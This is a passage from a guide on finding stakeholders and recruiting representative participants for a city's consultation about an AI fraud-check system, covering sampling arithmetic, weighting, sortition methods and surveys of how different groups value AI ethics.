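Ulrich warns that no method can establish the right boundary, but the questions help people see where they have drawn it and argue about it. A student who tried them in interviews commented under Ulrich's article that people liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible. Ulrich replied that the short versions are usually enough. A designer could ask, "Who loses out if this goes wrong, and who speaks for them?"

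### What each group knows

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, map stakeholders by what they know. They argue that assessments that rely only on machine learning specialists can miss problems that arise when people use a system in unexpected circumstances. Their map, adapted from earlier work, separates formal knowledge (theory), instrumental knowledge (how to use something) and personal knowledge (lived experience). It also separates the settings where the knowledge applies: machine learning, the field the data come from, and the wider surroundings, or "milieu".

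| Group | Kind of knowledge | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | Formal, instrumental, personal | Machine learning |
| Auditors | Formal, instrumental | Milieu |
| Experts in the field | Formal, instrumental | Field of the data |
| People subject to decisions | Personal | Field of the data and milieu |

A designer can use the map to check an existing list. If everyone on the city's list has formal knowledge, the city will learn little about what it's like to wait for rent money. The map is less useful for finding new groups. It has no obvious place for a landlord or a claimant's child, since the system makes no decision about either. It also shows people subject to decisions as having only personal knowledge, although a claimant who has filled in the same form for ten years has instrumental knowledge of it that the developers probably lack.

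### People behind the data

Past claimants, in the first row of the city's table, are easy to forget because they may have no further contact with the city. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) studies people in a similar position. It defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, such as volunteers who moderate a forum whose posts train a language model. This definition leaves out indirect stakeholders who have no influence on the system, such as a landlord whose tenant's rent is late.

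The researchers advertised in chat groups for academics, campaigners' mailing lists and moderators' forums. They interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. One paid moderator had not realised that her work was training AI. A volunteer moderator knew that hers was, but could stop contributing only by leaving a community she cared about. Another woman had labelled images for pay until a task required her to tag photographs of border crossings. She later became a campaigner for data workers' rights. One data worker was happy with her role. She used her clinical knowledge to label mental health sessions, and her employer let her refuse distressing ones.

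The researchers used these interviews to describe three typical figures: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner. The practitioners could explain a project to workshop participants and ask for their consent, but had no way to do the same for the people whose data was in a large public dataset.

Twelve interviews can show that some contributors are reluctant and what troubles them, but not how many feel this way. The advertisements also reached people who were already interested in AI or moderation. People who did not know that their writing trains a model were the least likely to reply.

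### Bystanders in shared spaces

Some systems affect people who happen to be nearby. Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026) looked for bystanders of shared e-scooters in Melbourne in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*. They first read research, local news, policy documents and accident reports, which gave them a broad list: pedestrians, cyclists, drivers, public authorities, public transport services and local businesses.

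They then used three months of trip data to decide which groups to put first. They measured how many trips began or ended within 10 metres of a footpath or cycle lane, or within 60 metres of places such as homes and offices. They also trained models to predict where trips would be most frequent at different times. Trips clustered around footpaths and, to a lesser extent, cycle lanes, so pedestrians and cyclists went to the top of the list. Residents near busy parking spots mattered at certain times, while public transport and businesses came lower. Local councils also ranked high because they regulate the scooters.

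This is a good way to find groups defined by place. The city could similarly map the districts where its system selects the most applications. But the ranking depends on how often people are close to scooters, not on how badly they can be hurt. A blind person who trips over a scooter once may have more at stake than a commuter who steps around one every day.

The data also couldn't show who was walking on the footpaths. Kegalle and colleagues interviewed 23 people: six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter company. All six pedestrians were between 18 and 34, so the researchers interviewed no older pedestrians about scooters blocking the way.

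### Asking a language model

A language model can produce a list of stakeholders in seconds. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 a description of a crewed NASA mission to the dwarf planet Ceres and asked for its stakeholders in 25 separate conversations. On average, the model found 6.76 of the 12 stakeholders on their own list. It also gave an average of 0.2 wrong answers per conversation and 4.8 that were too specific, such as a single NASA research programme.

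The model always named NASA's administration. It named the crew only about half the time, and often gave the committee that selects astronauts instead. It consistently missed the US government, which pays for the mission. (Some of the other misses matter less here, because the reference list also included things like communications networks.)

ChatGPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models would almost certainly score better, but the pattern of its mistakes is still useful. If a model has an even chance of naming the crew each time, the chance that five separate attempts all miss it is only 1 in 32. But repeating the question won't find a group the model never names. The city should combine several answers, then look for missing groups another way.

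Rettenmeier, Möller and Sauer (2026), in *From blur to blueprint*, did roughly this for a study of how to dismantle car batteries. They gave the same prompt to four AI tools and used the answers as the starting point for a workshop. People given a long list may look less carefully for what is missing, so the city could ask workshop participants for their own suggestions before showing them the AI's list.

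Models can also help people think of groups for themselves. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that uses a language model to suggest possible harms and stakeholders to people building AI applications. Among the study's 42 participants, those who used this tool came to think more about indirect stakeholders, possibly because it showed them some they didn't expect. A simpler version that named only one direct stakeholder per application had less effect. *Enhancing Stakeholder Analysis with AI* also reports that students at two universities identified stakeholders more completely with AI.

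A model can list a group but describe its role poorly. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki and Vakali (2025) asked a model about a system for screening job applicants. The answer included trade unions, but with the note that they may become stakeholders "if harms are reported". A designer who followed this would consult unions only after harms had been reported.

Omissions are also hard to test for without the people most likely to notice them. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) had AI agents play stakeholders and suggest risks of companion chatbots. The human workshops used for comparison included no mental health clinicians or social workers, so they couldn't show which risks those people would have added.

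### Overlapping groups and small cells

A person can belong to more than one group on the list. One of the city's caseworkers may also rent out a flat, and a claimant may care for another claimant. Siminyu and colleagues asked such interviewees the questions for each group they belonged to. That works well in an interview, but the city should count people as well as groups, because eight people could fill twelve places on its list and make the exercise look larger than it was.

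Categories also differ between countries. The British and American censuses ask about ethnicity or race, but the French census does not, so a company consulting people in all three countries can't check its participants against the same official categories. A group's importance can also vary by place. Kegalle and colleagues ranked businesses low in Melbourne, but cite research from Louisville, Kentucky, where demand for e-scooters was strongly associated with nearby shops, restaurants and bars.

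Combining characteristics quickly produces more groups than anyone can consult. Suppose the city records gender in 2 categories, age in 4, income in 4, district in 5 and command of the main language in 3. The number of possible combinations, or cells, is

2 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 480.

A sample of 1,000 people would average about two per cell. Even if all the cells were equally common in the population, chance would leave about 60 empty. Some combinations are rare, so the actual number would be higher. Two people are also too few to show what a group values.

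Taken one at a time, the five characteristics have 18 categories in total, and the categories of each characteristic would average at least 200 people. But a sample can have enough women, enough older people and enough people who know little of the main language without including anyone who belongs to all three groups. A compromise is to combine two characteristics at a time where there's reason to expect a problem. Any two give at most 20 cells, averaging at least 50 people each.

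### When to split a group and when to stop

A group is worth splitting when the system affects its members differently, or when some of them couldn't describe what happens to the others. Claimants who know little of the main language may lose their benefit because they can't read a letter asking for documents. Other claimants may never have thought of this, so the city should list the two groups separately. It has no such reason to separate claimants who rent houses from those who rent flats, even if its records make that easy. In doubtful cases it's usually better to split, since an unnecessary split adds a few interviews and a missed one can hide a serious harm.

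There is no exact rule for when to stop searching for stakeholders. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem impossible. It suggests thinking about who has little part in design decisions, who is most likely to be harmed, now or later, and who might benefit in ways nobody intended.

Interviewers often stop when further conversations add nothing new, as Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor did after 12 conversations. They can stop too early if everyone they ask knows the same people. The city could instead have two teams search separately, one starting with caseworkers and the other with an advice centre. Suppose the first team lists 20 groups, the second lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 15 groups, or 80%. If it has also found 80% of all groups,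 the total is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing.

Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, but the method assumes that the two searches are independent. Both teams will probably miss the groups that are hardest to see, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. For example, some people who are entitled to housing benefit may never apply because they expect to be treated as suspects. They have no case file, no caseworker has met them, and the advice centre may not know them either.

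## Choosing and recruiting the participants

The city now has a list of 23 groups and needs to recruit participants from them. Officials will probably want the participants to be "representative", but that word can mean at least three things, and people who are representative in one sense may not be in another.

### What "representative" can mean

In the 1890s the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying a country through a sample that was an "approximate miniature" of its population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how controversial this was, since some statisticians thought only a full count was acceptable. In a miniature of the city, 8% of participants claim housing benefit, because 8% of adults do.

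*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts the miniature with coverage, nicknamed "Noah's Ark". A sample has coverage if it contains at least one member of every relevant group, in any proportions.

Organisers can also aim to include the full range of views. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) argue in *Discursive Representation* that a democratic body can represent discourses, or shared ways of understanding an issue, as well as persons and groups. For example, one person may see fraud checks as protecting public money and another as treating poor people like criminals. A panel could include both outlooks even if few people in the city hold one of them.

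| Aim | A panel of 50 for the city | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 4 claimants and 46 other adults | Would most adults accept a two-week delay in payments? |
| Coverage of groups | Two people from each of the 23 groups, and four more | Whom could the checks harm, and how? |
| Range of views | Several people for each main outlook, however rare | Which arguments should the city consider? |

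No sample matches its population in every respect. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes that a sample can be representative on one parameter but not another. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group plans a congress to represent all of humanity but can't settle whether one member would represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards.

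Random selection partly solves this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of characteristics. If every adult has the same chance of selection, a large sample will probably resemble the population even in characteristics nobody thought to check. But any particular sample can still differ greatly from the population by chance. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman therefore applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample it produces.

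When organisers choose the characteristics, their own ideals can influence the choice. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, yet they picked one with few black and foreign-born residents and left black residents out of their results. They reported how many schoolchildren thought the white race was the best on earth, but didn't count any black pupils' answers. Many readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country.

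### Mirroring the public or favouring those most affected

A panel that mirrors the city gives claimants 4 of its 50 places, although they have the most to lose. Supporters of mirroring can reply that it stops organisers from filling the room with people who agree with them, and that only a mirrored panel can show what the public as a whole would accept. Critics answer that a small group will lose every vote on such a panel, much as it would in a vote of the whole city.

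This dispute came up over Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways for the public to help decide how AI systems behave. OpenAI wanted methods that could work with at least 500 people, and it defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" discuss and decide a question. Most of the teams had a representative sample write statements and vote on one another's, then used software to find the statements with wide support.

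For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly read the teams' reports and questioned members of several teams. They think representative samples are a good start, since such samples correct the assumption that all users have the same experience. But they argue that small, marginal groups will stay marginal, because larger groups outvote them or organisers address them in the wrong language. Only one team, Inclusive AI, deliberately sought out people whom a representative sample might neglect, namely people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South. Moats and Ganguly suggest participants could instead be chosen representatives of particular communities with a stake in the outcome.

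They also tried a small discussion of their own with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints that the examples were too Western, but the teachers didn't mind. One of them worried about something else: if teachers across the country got similar questions from ChatGPT, students could learn to predict the quiz. A general sample of 500 adults would contain few teachers and might well have missed this. (The discussion was informal, and the researchers found the teachers through personal contacts, so it can't show how many teachers share the worry.)

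Community representatives have weaknesses too. Chasalow and Levy report that the US Department of Agriculture once relied on volunteer farmers to estimate the crops in their districts. It valued them for their unusually good judgement, not for being typical. By the 1920s the estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the volunteers. The department therefore began asking farmers only about their own farms, and later chose farms at random. A tenants' association that speaks for the city's claimants could be wrong about them in the same way.

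OpenAI had not answered Moats and Ganguly when they wrote, but its employee Teddy Lee had already described a possible reply in the talk *Collective Alignment* (2024). Lee suggests that a policy should need majority support overall and a minimum level of support in every demographic group. If one group's support is low, the company can investigate why. He also wants to recruit people who don't use OpenAI's products, and to let the public decide what a chatbot should achieve while experts draft the detailed behaviour.

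Requiring a minimum level of support from each group would stop a large group from outvoting a small one. But this rule protects only the groups that the organisers record, and it lets a group block a policy without helping it get its own concerns discussed. The rule also works only if the sample includes enough people from each group to measure that group's support. A representative sample of 500 contains about five people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so one person changing their mind would move that group's measured support by about 20 percentage points.

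### How many people a small group needs

The city's 5,000 claimants with little command of the main language are 1% of its adults. If a group's share of the population is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* people contains none of its members is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a sample of 100 this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the city needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) = 298.1,

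which means 299 people.

One person can't show what a group values, however. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 members of the group, though chance could easily make it 5 or 15. How much can 10 people reveal about 5,000? Statisticians usually answer with a margin of error, the distance within which the sample's result will fall from the true figure in about 95% of samples. If a share *s* of the group gives some answer and *m* members take part, the margin is about

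1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*).

The margin is largest when opinion is evenly split. With *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 10, it is 31 percentage points. A result of 50% would then be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the city would not know whether most of the group objects to the checks.

Deliberately recruiting 200 members of the group among the 1,000 participants reduces the group's margin of error to about 7 points. But the group then makes up 20% of the sample and only 1% of the population, which distorts any figure for the whole city. If 80% of the group and 30% of everyone else object to the checks, 40% of the participants will object, compared with 30.5% of the city.

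Weighting corrects this. Each person's answer gets the weight

*w* = share of their group in the population ÷ share of their group in the sample.

Members of the small group each count as 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 of a person, and the others as 0.99 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2375. Uneven weights make the overall result less precise, since the city has paid for 200 answers that barely affect it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

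*n*ₑ = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ 1,225.6 ≈ 816.

| | Random sample of 1,000 | 200 from the group and 800 others |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | About 10 | 200 |
| Margin of error for the group | 31 points | 7 points |
| Effective sample for the whole city | 1,000 | 816 |
| Margin of error for the whole city | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |

This is a very good trade because the city loses 0.3 points of precision overall but learns far more about the people the system could harm most. The city should also report this group's answers separately, since the small weight of 0.05 applies only to citywide figures, which the answers will barely affect.

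Not every group can have 200 participants, because 23 groups of that size would take 4,600 people. Weighting also doesn't work for a panel that meets and talks. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) points out that an assembly can't count a member more than once, as an analyst can with a survey respondent. A member with a weight of 0.05 in the analysis can also still speak for as long as anyone else.

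### When interviewers can stop

The city may not need percentages for every group. If it wants to find out what can go wrong for landlords, it can interview them one by one until further interviews add nothing new. Researchers call this point saturation and often use it to decide when to stop interviewing.

The formula for missing a group also shows how far to trust this rule. If a share *q* of landlords would mention some concern, the chance that *n* interviews all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Twelve interviews will almost certainly reveal a concern that half of landlords share, but they have a 7% chance of missing one that a fifth share and a 28% chance of missing one that a tenth share. Three interviews in a row with nothing new are weak evidence that interviewers have heard everything, because any three interviews have a 73% chance of missing a concern that a tenth of landlords share.

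These figures assume that interviewers choose landlords at random. In practice, interviewers often find each participant through the previous one, and the interviews may then stop producing new information only because the participants are alike. Kegalle and colleagues could have interviewed 20 more young pedestrians in Melbourne and still not learned how a scooter on the footpath affects an 80-year-old.

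People may also all keep quiet about the same thing. Claimants who fear losing their benefit may not tell a city employee that they misunderstood the form and misreported their income. The city would then reach saturation after ten interviews without hearing about one of the main causes of false alarms.

It makes sense to apply the rule to each group separately, then test it by interviewing people unlike those already interviewed. For landlords, that might be someone who lets a single room in their own home. If this person raises several new concerns, the interviews stopped too early.

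### Losses during recruitment

Participants are rarely a random sample of their group, although the calculations so far treat them as one. This is because organisers lose people at each stage of recruitment, and lose more from some groups than from others.

The sampling frame is the list from which organisers choose people to invite, so nobody missing from it can take part. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that German practitioners sample municipalities and then residents, while French assemblies recruit by dialling random telephone numbers. A telephone sample leaves out people without a phone, and an address list leaves out people who sleep on friends' sofas. Lee's talk mentions officials in Taiwan who combine phone numbers with door-knocking to avoid relying on people who read their email.

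Organisers then send the invitation, and most people decline or never reply. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* reports that the initial response rate to such invitations is usually well below 10%. People with less money, less spare time, fewer skills or less interest in politics are less likely to attend.

The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible people. Only 1,715 of them, about 3%, volunteered for the 110 places. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that people were more likely to volunteer if they were more educated, older, urban, male or non-white.

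The subject of an invitation can also affect who accepts it. Moats and Ganguly report that OpenAI noticed people anxious about AI were perhaps less willing to join its programme. Moats and Ganguly doubt that such people would want a chatbot to lead their discussion, as some of the teams' designs required.

Some volunteers then fail a screening, for example because they can't pass a reading test or don't have a computer. Others begin but don't finish.

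Many AI researchers avoid most of this work by using a crowdwork panel, a website whose members do short online tasks for pay. This is fast and cheap, and the website can often supply people who match the national population on age and sex. But everyone on the panel has internet access, can read the instructions, has the time and has chosen to do online tasks, so a 70-year-old who answers surveys online every day may have little in common with one who has never used the internet. These websites may also favour members whose earlier work clients approved, which makes it harder for newcomers and people who write the language badly to get into studies.

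Pay can bring in people who couldn't otherwise afford to spend a day at a meeting. The amount should cover childcare and lost wages. The city also needs to check whether the payment counts as income, because if it does, a claimant who accepts it could lose some housing benefit. Officials could exempt the payment, but claimants will need to know about the exemption before they decide.

Small losses at each stage add up. The rates below, which are invented, compare the claimants who know little of the main language with everyone else in an online survey.

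| Stage | Everyone else | Claimants with little of the main language |
|---|---|---|
| On the sampling frame | 90% | 60% |
| Read and understand the invitation | 50% | 20% |
| Agree to take part | 10% | 5% |
| Pass the screening | 90% | 60% |
| Finish | 90% | 70% |
| All stages together | 3.6% | 0.25% |

The larger rate is never more than two and a half times the smaller one at any stage, but by the end the difference is more than fourteenfold. Even if the city invited all 5,000 members of the group, only about 13 would finish. It could not recruit the 200 it wanted, and no weighting would make up for the shortfall.

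The city could improve on this by using its own benefit records, which list every claimant, as the sampling frame. If it also translates the letter and the questions, offers telephone interviews and pays people properly, perhaps half the group will read the letter, and they may agree, pass and finish at the same rates as everyone else. About 4% of the group (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) would then finish, or about 200 people. Reaching that number would still require inviting all 5,000, so the usual random sample of addresses would fall far short.

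### Selection by lottery

For a panel that meets to discuss a question, organisers increasingly choose members by lottery, a method known as sortition. The best-known panels are citizens' assemblies, such as the one in Ireland whose recommendation led to a referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018. Organisers invite a large random sample of residents to volunteer, then draw the panel from those who do. They also set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must contain between 19 and 21 women.

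The use of lotteries is growing quickly. Flanigan and Volić (2026) report in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that Panelot, a free website for running them, selected the members of 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

Suppose the city invites 10,000 adults at random, of whom 800 are claimants and 9,200 are not. If 1% of the claimants and 4% of the others volunteer, only 8 of the 376 volunteers will be claimants. A panel of 50 drawn from them by simple lottery would include about one claimant on average, and about a third of the time it would include none. The city can instead reserve 4 of the 50 places for claimants, to match their share of the population.

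| | Claimants | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 800 | 9,200 |
| Volunteer | 8 (1%) | 368 (4%) |
| Places on the panel | 4 | 46 |
| Chance of a place after volunteering | 50% | 12.5% |
| Chance of a place for each person invited | 1% × 50% = 0.5% | 4% × 12.5% = 0.5% |

Claimants who volunteer are four times as likely to get a place as other volunteers. Invited claimants are only a quarter as likely to volunteer as other invitees, so everyone invited has the same 0.5% chance of a place.

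The general version of this correction comes from Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues. If person *i* has a probability *q*ᵢ of volunteering, and the panel has *k* places, their method gives each volunteer the chance

π*ᵢ* = *k* × (1/*q*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1/*q* over all volunteers).

In the example, 1/*q* is 100 for a claimant and 25 for anyone else. The sum is 8 × 100 + 368 × 25 = 10,000, the number of people invited. A claimant's chance is therefore 50 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 50%, as in the table.

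The city knows *q* for claimants because it knows whom it invited and who volunteered. Organisers usually have such details only about volunteers, and they need *q* for combinations of many characteristics. Flanigan and colleagues estimate *q* by comparing volunteers with a general survey of the population. Their model starts from a basic probability of volunteering, which was 8.8% for Climate Assembly UK, and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 for each characteristic, such as age group or education. The lowest estimated probability for any volunteer was 0.78%.

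They then tested the method on an artificial population of 60 million. The method gave everyone close to the same chance of a place, whereas an older one used by the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others up to 1.3 times an equal chance. But the estimated probabilities in this test were correct by construction, so it shows that the correction works if *q* is right, which is harder to establish with real people.

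### Quotas and equal chances

Most organisers don't estimate *q*. They set quotas and then try to treat volunteers as equally as those quotas allow. Finding any panel that meets a long list of quotas is hard. Older software added people one at a time until it had a panel that met the quotas, which often gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed LEXIMIN, a method that builds a set of panels meeting the quotas and gives each panel a probability of being chosen. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. They compared it with the older software on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The older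 software gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

LEXIMIN makes the chances of selection as equal as it can among volunteers, not among everyone invited. This matters when quotas are loose. If the city asked for between 3 and 5 claimants, LEXIMIN would always choose 3, because each place for a claimant lowers the chances of the 368 other volunteers. An invited claimant would then have a 0.375% chance of selection, compared with 0.51% for anyone else invited. A city that uses this method should set the quota for claimants at exactly 4.

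De Azevedo and Gölz point out that LEXIMIN may also spread its probabilities over only a few panels, so that some volunteers almost always serve together or never do. In the city, it could give each of the eight claimants a 50% chance by tossing a coin between claimants 1 to 4 and claimants 5 to 8. If the first four all heard about the panel from the same advice centre, there would be a 50% chance of a panel without any claimants who heard about it elsewhere. De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance, so any of the 70 possible sets of four claimants can come up. Their software managed this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. The resulting panels tended to include more combinations of characteristics, such as young women without a degree, and were more likely to meet quotas that the researchers had deliberately left out.

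But this method doesn't correct a loose quota either. With 3 to 5 claimants allowed, about 83% of the possible panels contain only 3.

Organisers must also choose which characteristics get quotas. Age, sex and education are common choices, but people who claim housing benefit might feel better represented by another claimant than by someone their own age. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies this by showing people pairs of imaginary panel members and asking which would represent them better. Quotas can also tempt people to lie. A volunteer who falsely says they claim housing benefit raises their chance of a place on the city's panel from 12.5% to about 50%, so the city should check such claims against its records.

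A public draw can help people trust the result. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers prepared 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999 and used lottery machines to pick one. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of being selected was 4.7%. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, develop this approach for general use.

Some members will drop out after the draw. If each of the four claimants has a 20% chance of leaving, the chance that all four stay is only 41%. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing replacements in advance, using data on past dropouts to predict which gaps will appear.

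A group that makes up 1% of the population is due half a place on a panel of 50, so even a perfect lottery will often leave it with none. Where a city or region holds panels regularly, organisers can make up for this over time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) looks for ways to give small groups places across a series of panels while keeping each panel proportional for large groups. The city could guarantee its 5,000 claimants who know little of the main language a place on every second panel. This is less useful if the panel that decides about fraud checks has no place for them.

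### When volunteers differ from those who refuse

The equal 0.5% chance depends on the assumption that, within each group, whether someone volunteers is unrelated to what they think. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues assume that a person's probability of volunteering depends only on characteristics the organisers have recorded. If it also depends on something else, the panel will have the right number of claimants, but they won't be representative of claimants in general.

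Trust in the benefits office is an obvious possibility. Imagine that half of the 800 invited claimants trust it and half don't. Those who trust it volunteer at a rate of 1.75%, and the others at 0.25%. The average is still 1%, which still gives 8 volunteers, but 7 of them trust the office and 1 doesn't. Each volunteer has a 50% chance of a place, so an invited claimant who trusts the office has a 0.875% chance of serving. For one who distrusts it, the chance is 0.125%, one-seventh as high. Two of the four claimants on the panel ought to distrust the office, but the average number who do will be only 0.5.

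The city could not detect this from its records, because the panel would match the population on every characteristic in the quotas. Drawing the lottery again would not help, because most of the people who could correct the mix did not volunteer. Weighting survey answers by group has the same weakness, because it lets claimants who answered stand in for those who didn't. That is safe only if both would have given similar answers.

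The city could telephone a random selection of claimants who ignored the letter and ask one question about trust. If their answers differ greatly from the volunteers', the volunteers don't represent claimants' trust in the city, though those who distrust it most may not answer the phone. The city could also add a quota for trust. Involve's *Representative*, guidance for organisers of assemblies, notes that recruiting by attitude requires reliable data on how common each attitude is in the population. A quota also requires enough distrustful volunteers. With only one among the eight, the city would have to invite twice as many claimants to expect the two it needs, and both would have to serve.

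Climate Assembly UK ran into this difficulty. Its organisers recorded how concerned each volunteer was about climate change. People who were "not at all concerned" were due 6.5 of the 110 places, but only 4 of the 1,715 volunteers gave that answer. At that response rate, the organisers would have had to invite nearly 100,000 people, instead of the 60,000 they did invite, to expect enough of them.

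## What studies show when different people are asked

Recruiting a wide range of people is slow and expensive, so the city needs to know how much doing so would change the answers. Researchers have put the same questions to different groups, drawn many samples from one dataset, and trained AI models on different groups' ratings. The choice of participants sometimes made almost no difference and sometimes changed which AI model ranked highest.

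### AI practitioners and the public

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed three groups in the United States: a sample of 743 people that matched the census on characteristics such as age, race and income; 175 people who worked with AI; and 755 crowdworkers. Participants picked the five they considered most important from a list of 12 values. They also rated values for particular systems, such as one that decides on bank loans, and said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

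In the census-matched sample, 76% of people put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most values as less important when they considered particular systems. Crowdworkers' choices were close to those of the census-matched sample.

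All three groups put privacy ahead of performance, and safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency. They disagreed most about whether to put fairness ahead of performance. The public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned towards fairness, but this difference was no longer significant once Jakesch and colleagues controlled for politics and other characteristics.

The kind of system often affected people's answers more than the group they belonged to. People cared less about fairness in a system that recommends films than in one that decides on loans, and this difference was about three times as large as the difference between practitioners and the public. For privacy, the two differences were about equal. The city will therefore learn more by asking about its housing benefit checks than about AI in general.

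Practitioners may have given lower ratings partly because fewer of them were women (40%, against 52% of the public sample) or Black (2.2%, against 15%). Women and Black participants rated most values as more important than others did, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that the difference in gender and race explains about 15% of the gap. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal, which explains an estimated 27% of their different view of fairness. Even if these estimates describe real causes, most of the gap in ratings would remain at an AI company whose staff matched the public in gender and race.

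The rest might come from practitioners' training or work, or from how the researchers found them. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and they may not resemble those who ignored it. The researchers also removed everyone who failed more than one attention check, which cut the public sample by 31% and the other two by about 20%. The 516 people left in the public sample may no longer match the census.

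Liberals were more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, but people who reported experiences of discrimination were not. This result should make organisers wary of guessing what a group values.

### Differences within a group

Practitioners differed from the public on average, but people within each group also differed greatly from one another. Jakesch and colleagues tried to predict each person's ratings from the system in question, the person's group, and characteristics such as age, race, education and politics. Together, these factors accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings and 3% to 8% of the variation in choices between conflicting values.

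Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Much of it may be real disagreement among people who belong to the same groups. One practitioner's answers are therefore a poor guide to what other practitioners think, and the same is probably true of claimants and landlords.

The survey reveals little about the reasons for these disagreements. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview-based study of AI practitioners, points out that ratings give limited information about how people reason through a dilemma. Two people may both choose fairness, one because of a rejected loan application and the other because of a university course.

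### People who use AI and people who don't

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for its Public Record, a new series of surveys about AI. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its online panel in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Weighting then made the sample closer to the national population.

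Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worry about AI causing job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. Daily users at work are also less likely to worry that people will rely on AI until they can't think for themselves (46%, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work). A company that surveyed only daily users at work would therefore find a level of worry about job losses ten points below the national figure of 64%.

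Heavy users are much closer to everyone else on regulation. Among the about 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, 74% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. But these users trusted AI companies more than the public did, and a smaller share of them wanted to slow or stop AI development.

People who use AI may be less afraid of it because using it eases their fears, or because worried people are less likely to start. Anthropic suggests that people may learn skills from experience that make their jobs feel safer, or find out what AI can't do. But the same gap could appear even if using AI never changed anyone's mind. Suppose 620 out of 1,000 people worry about job losses, and 270 of the worried people and 230 of the others start using AI. Then 54% of users and 70% of non-users will be worried.

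Other differences between the groups may help explain why users worry less. The heaviest users tend to be young, male, urban, employed and university-educated. Education probably can't explain the difference, though, because Americans with postgraduate degrees worry more about job losses than those who stopped after high school.

A sample of AI users will understate the public's fear under either explanation, so the cause makes little difference to the choice of participants. But knowing the cause is important for predicting whether that fear will fade as more people use AI.

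### Why two large studies can't be compared directly

*What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews about AI that Anthropic offered in December 2025 to everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories.

| | Public Record | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51,993 Americans | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries |
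| Selection | Online panel with quotas and weights | Any user who accepted the invitation |
| How people gave their hopes | Chose three from a list of 17 | Said what AI would do for them if they had a magic wand |
| Most common hope | Curing diseases (48%) | Professional excellence (19%) |
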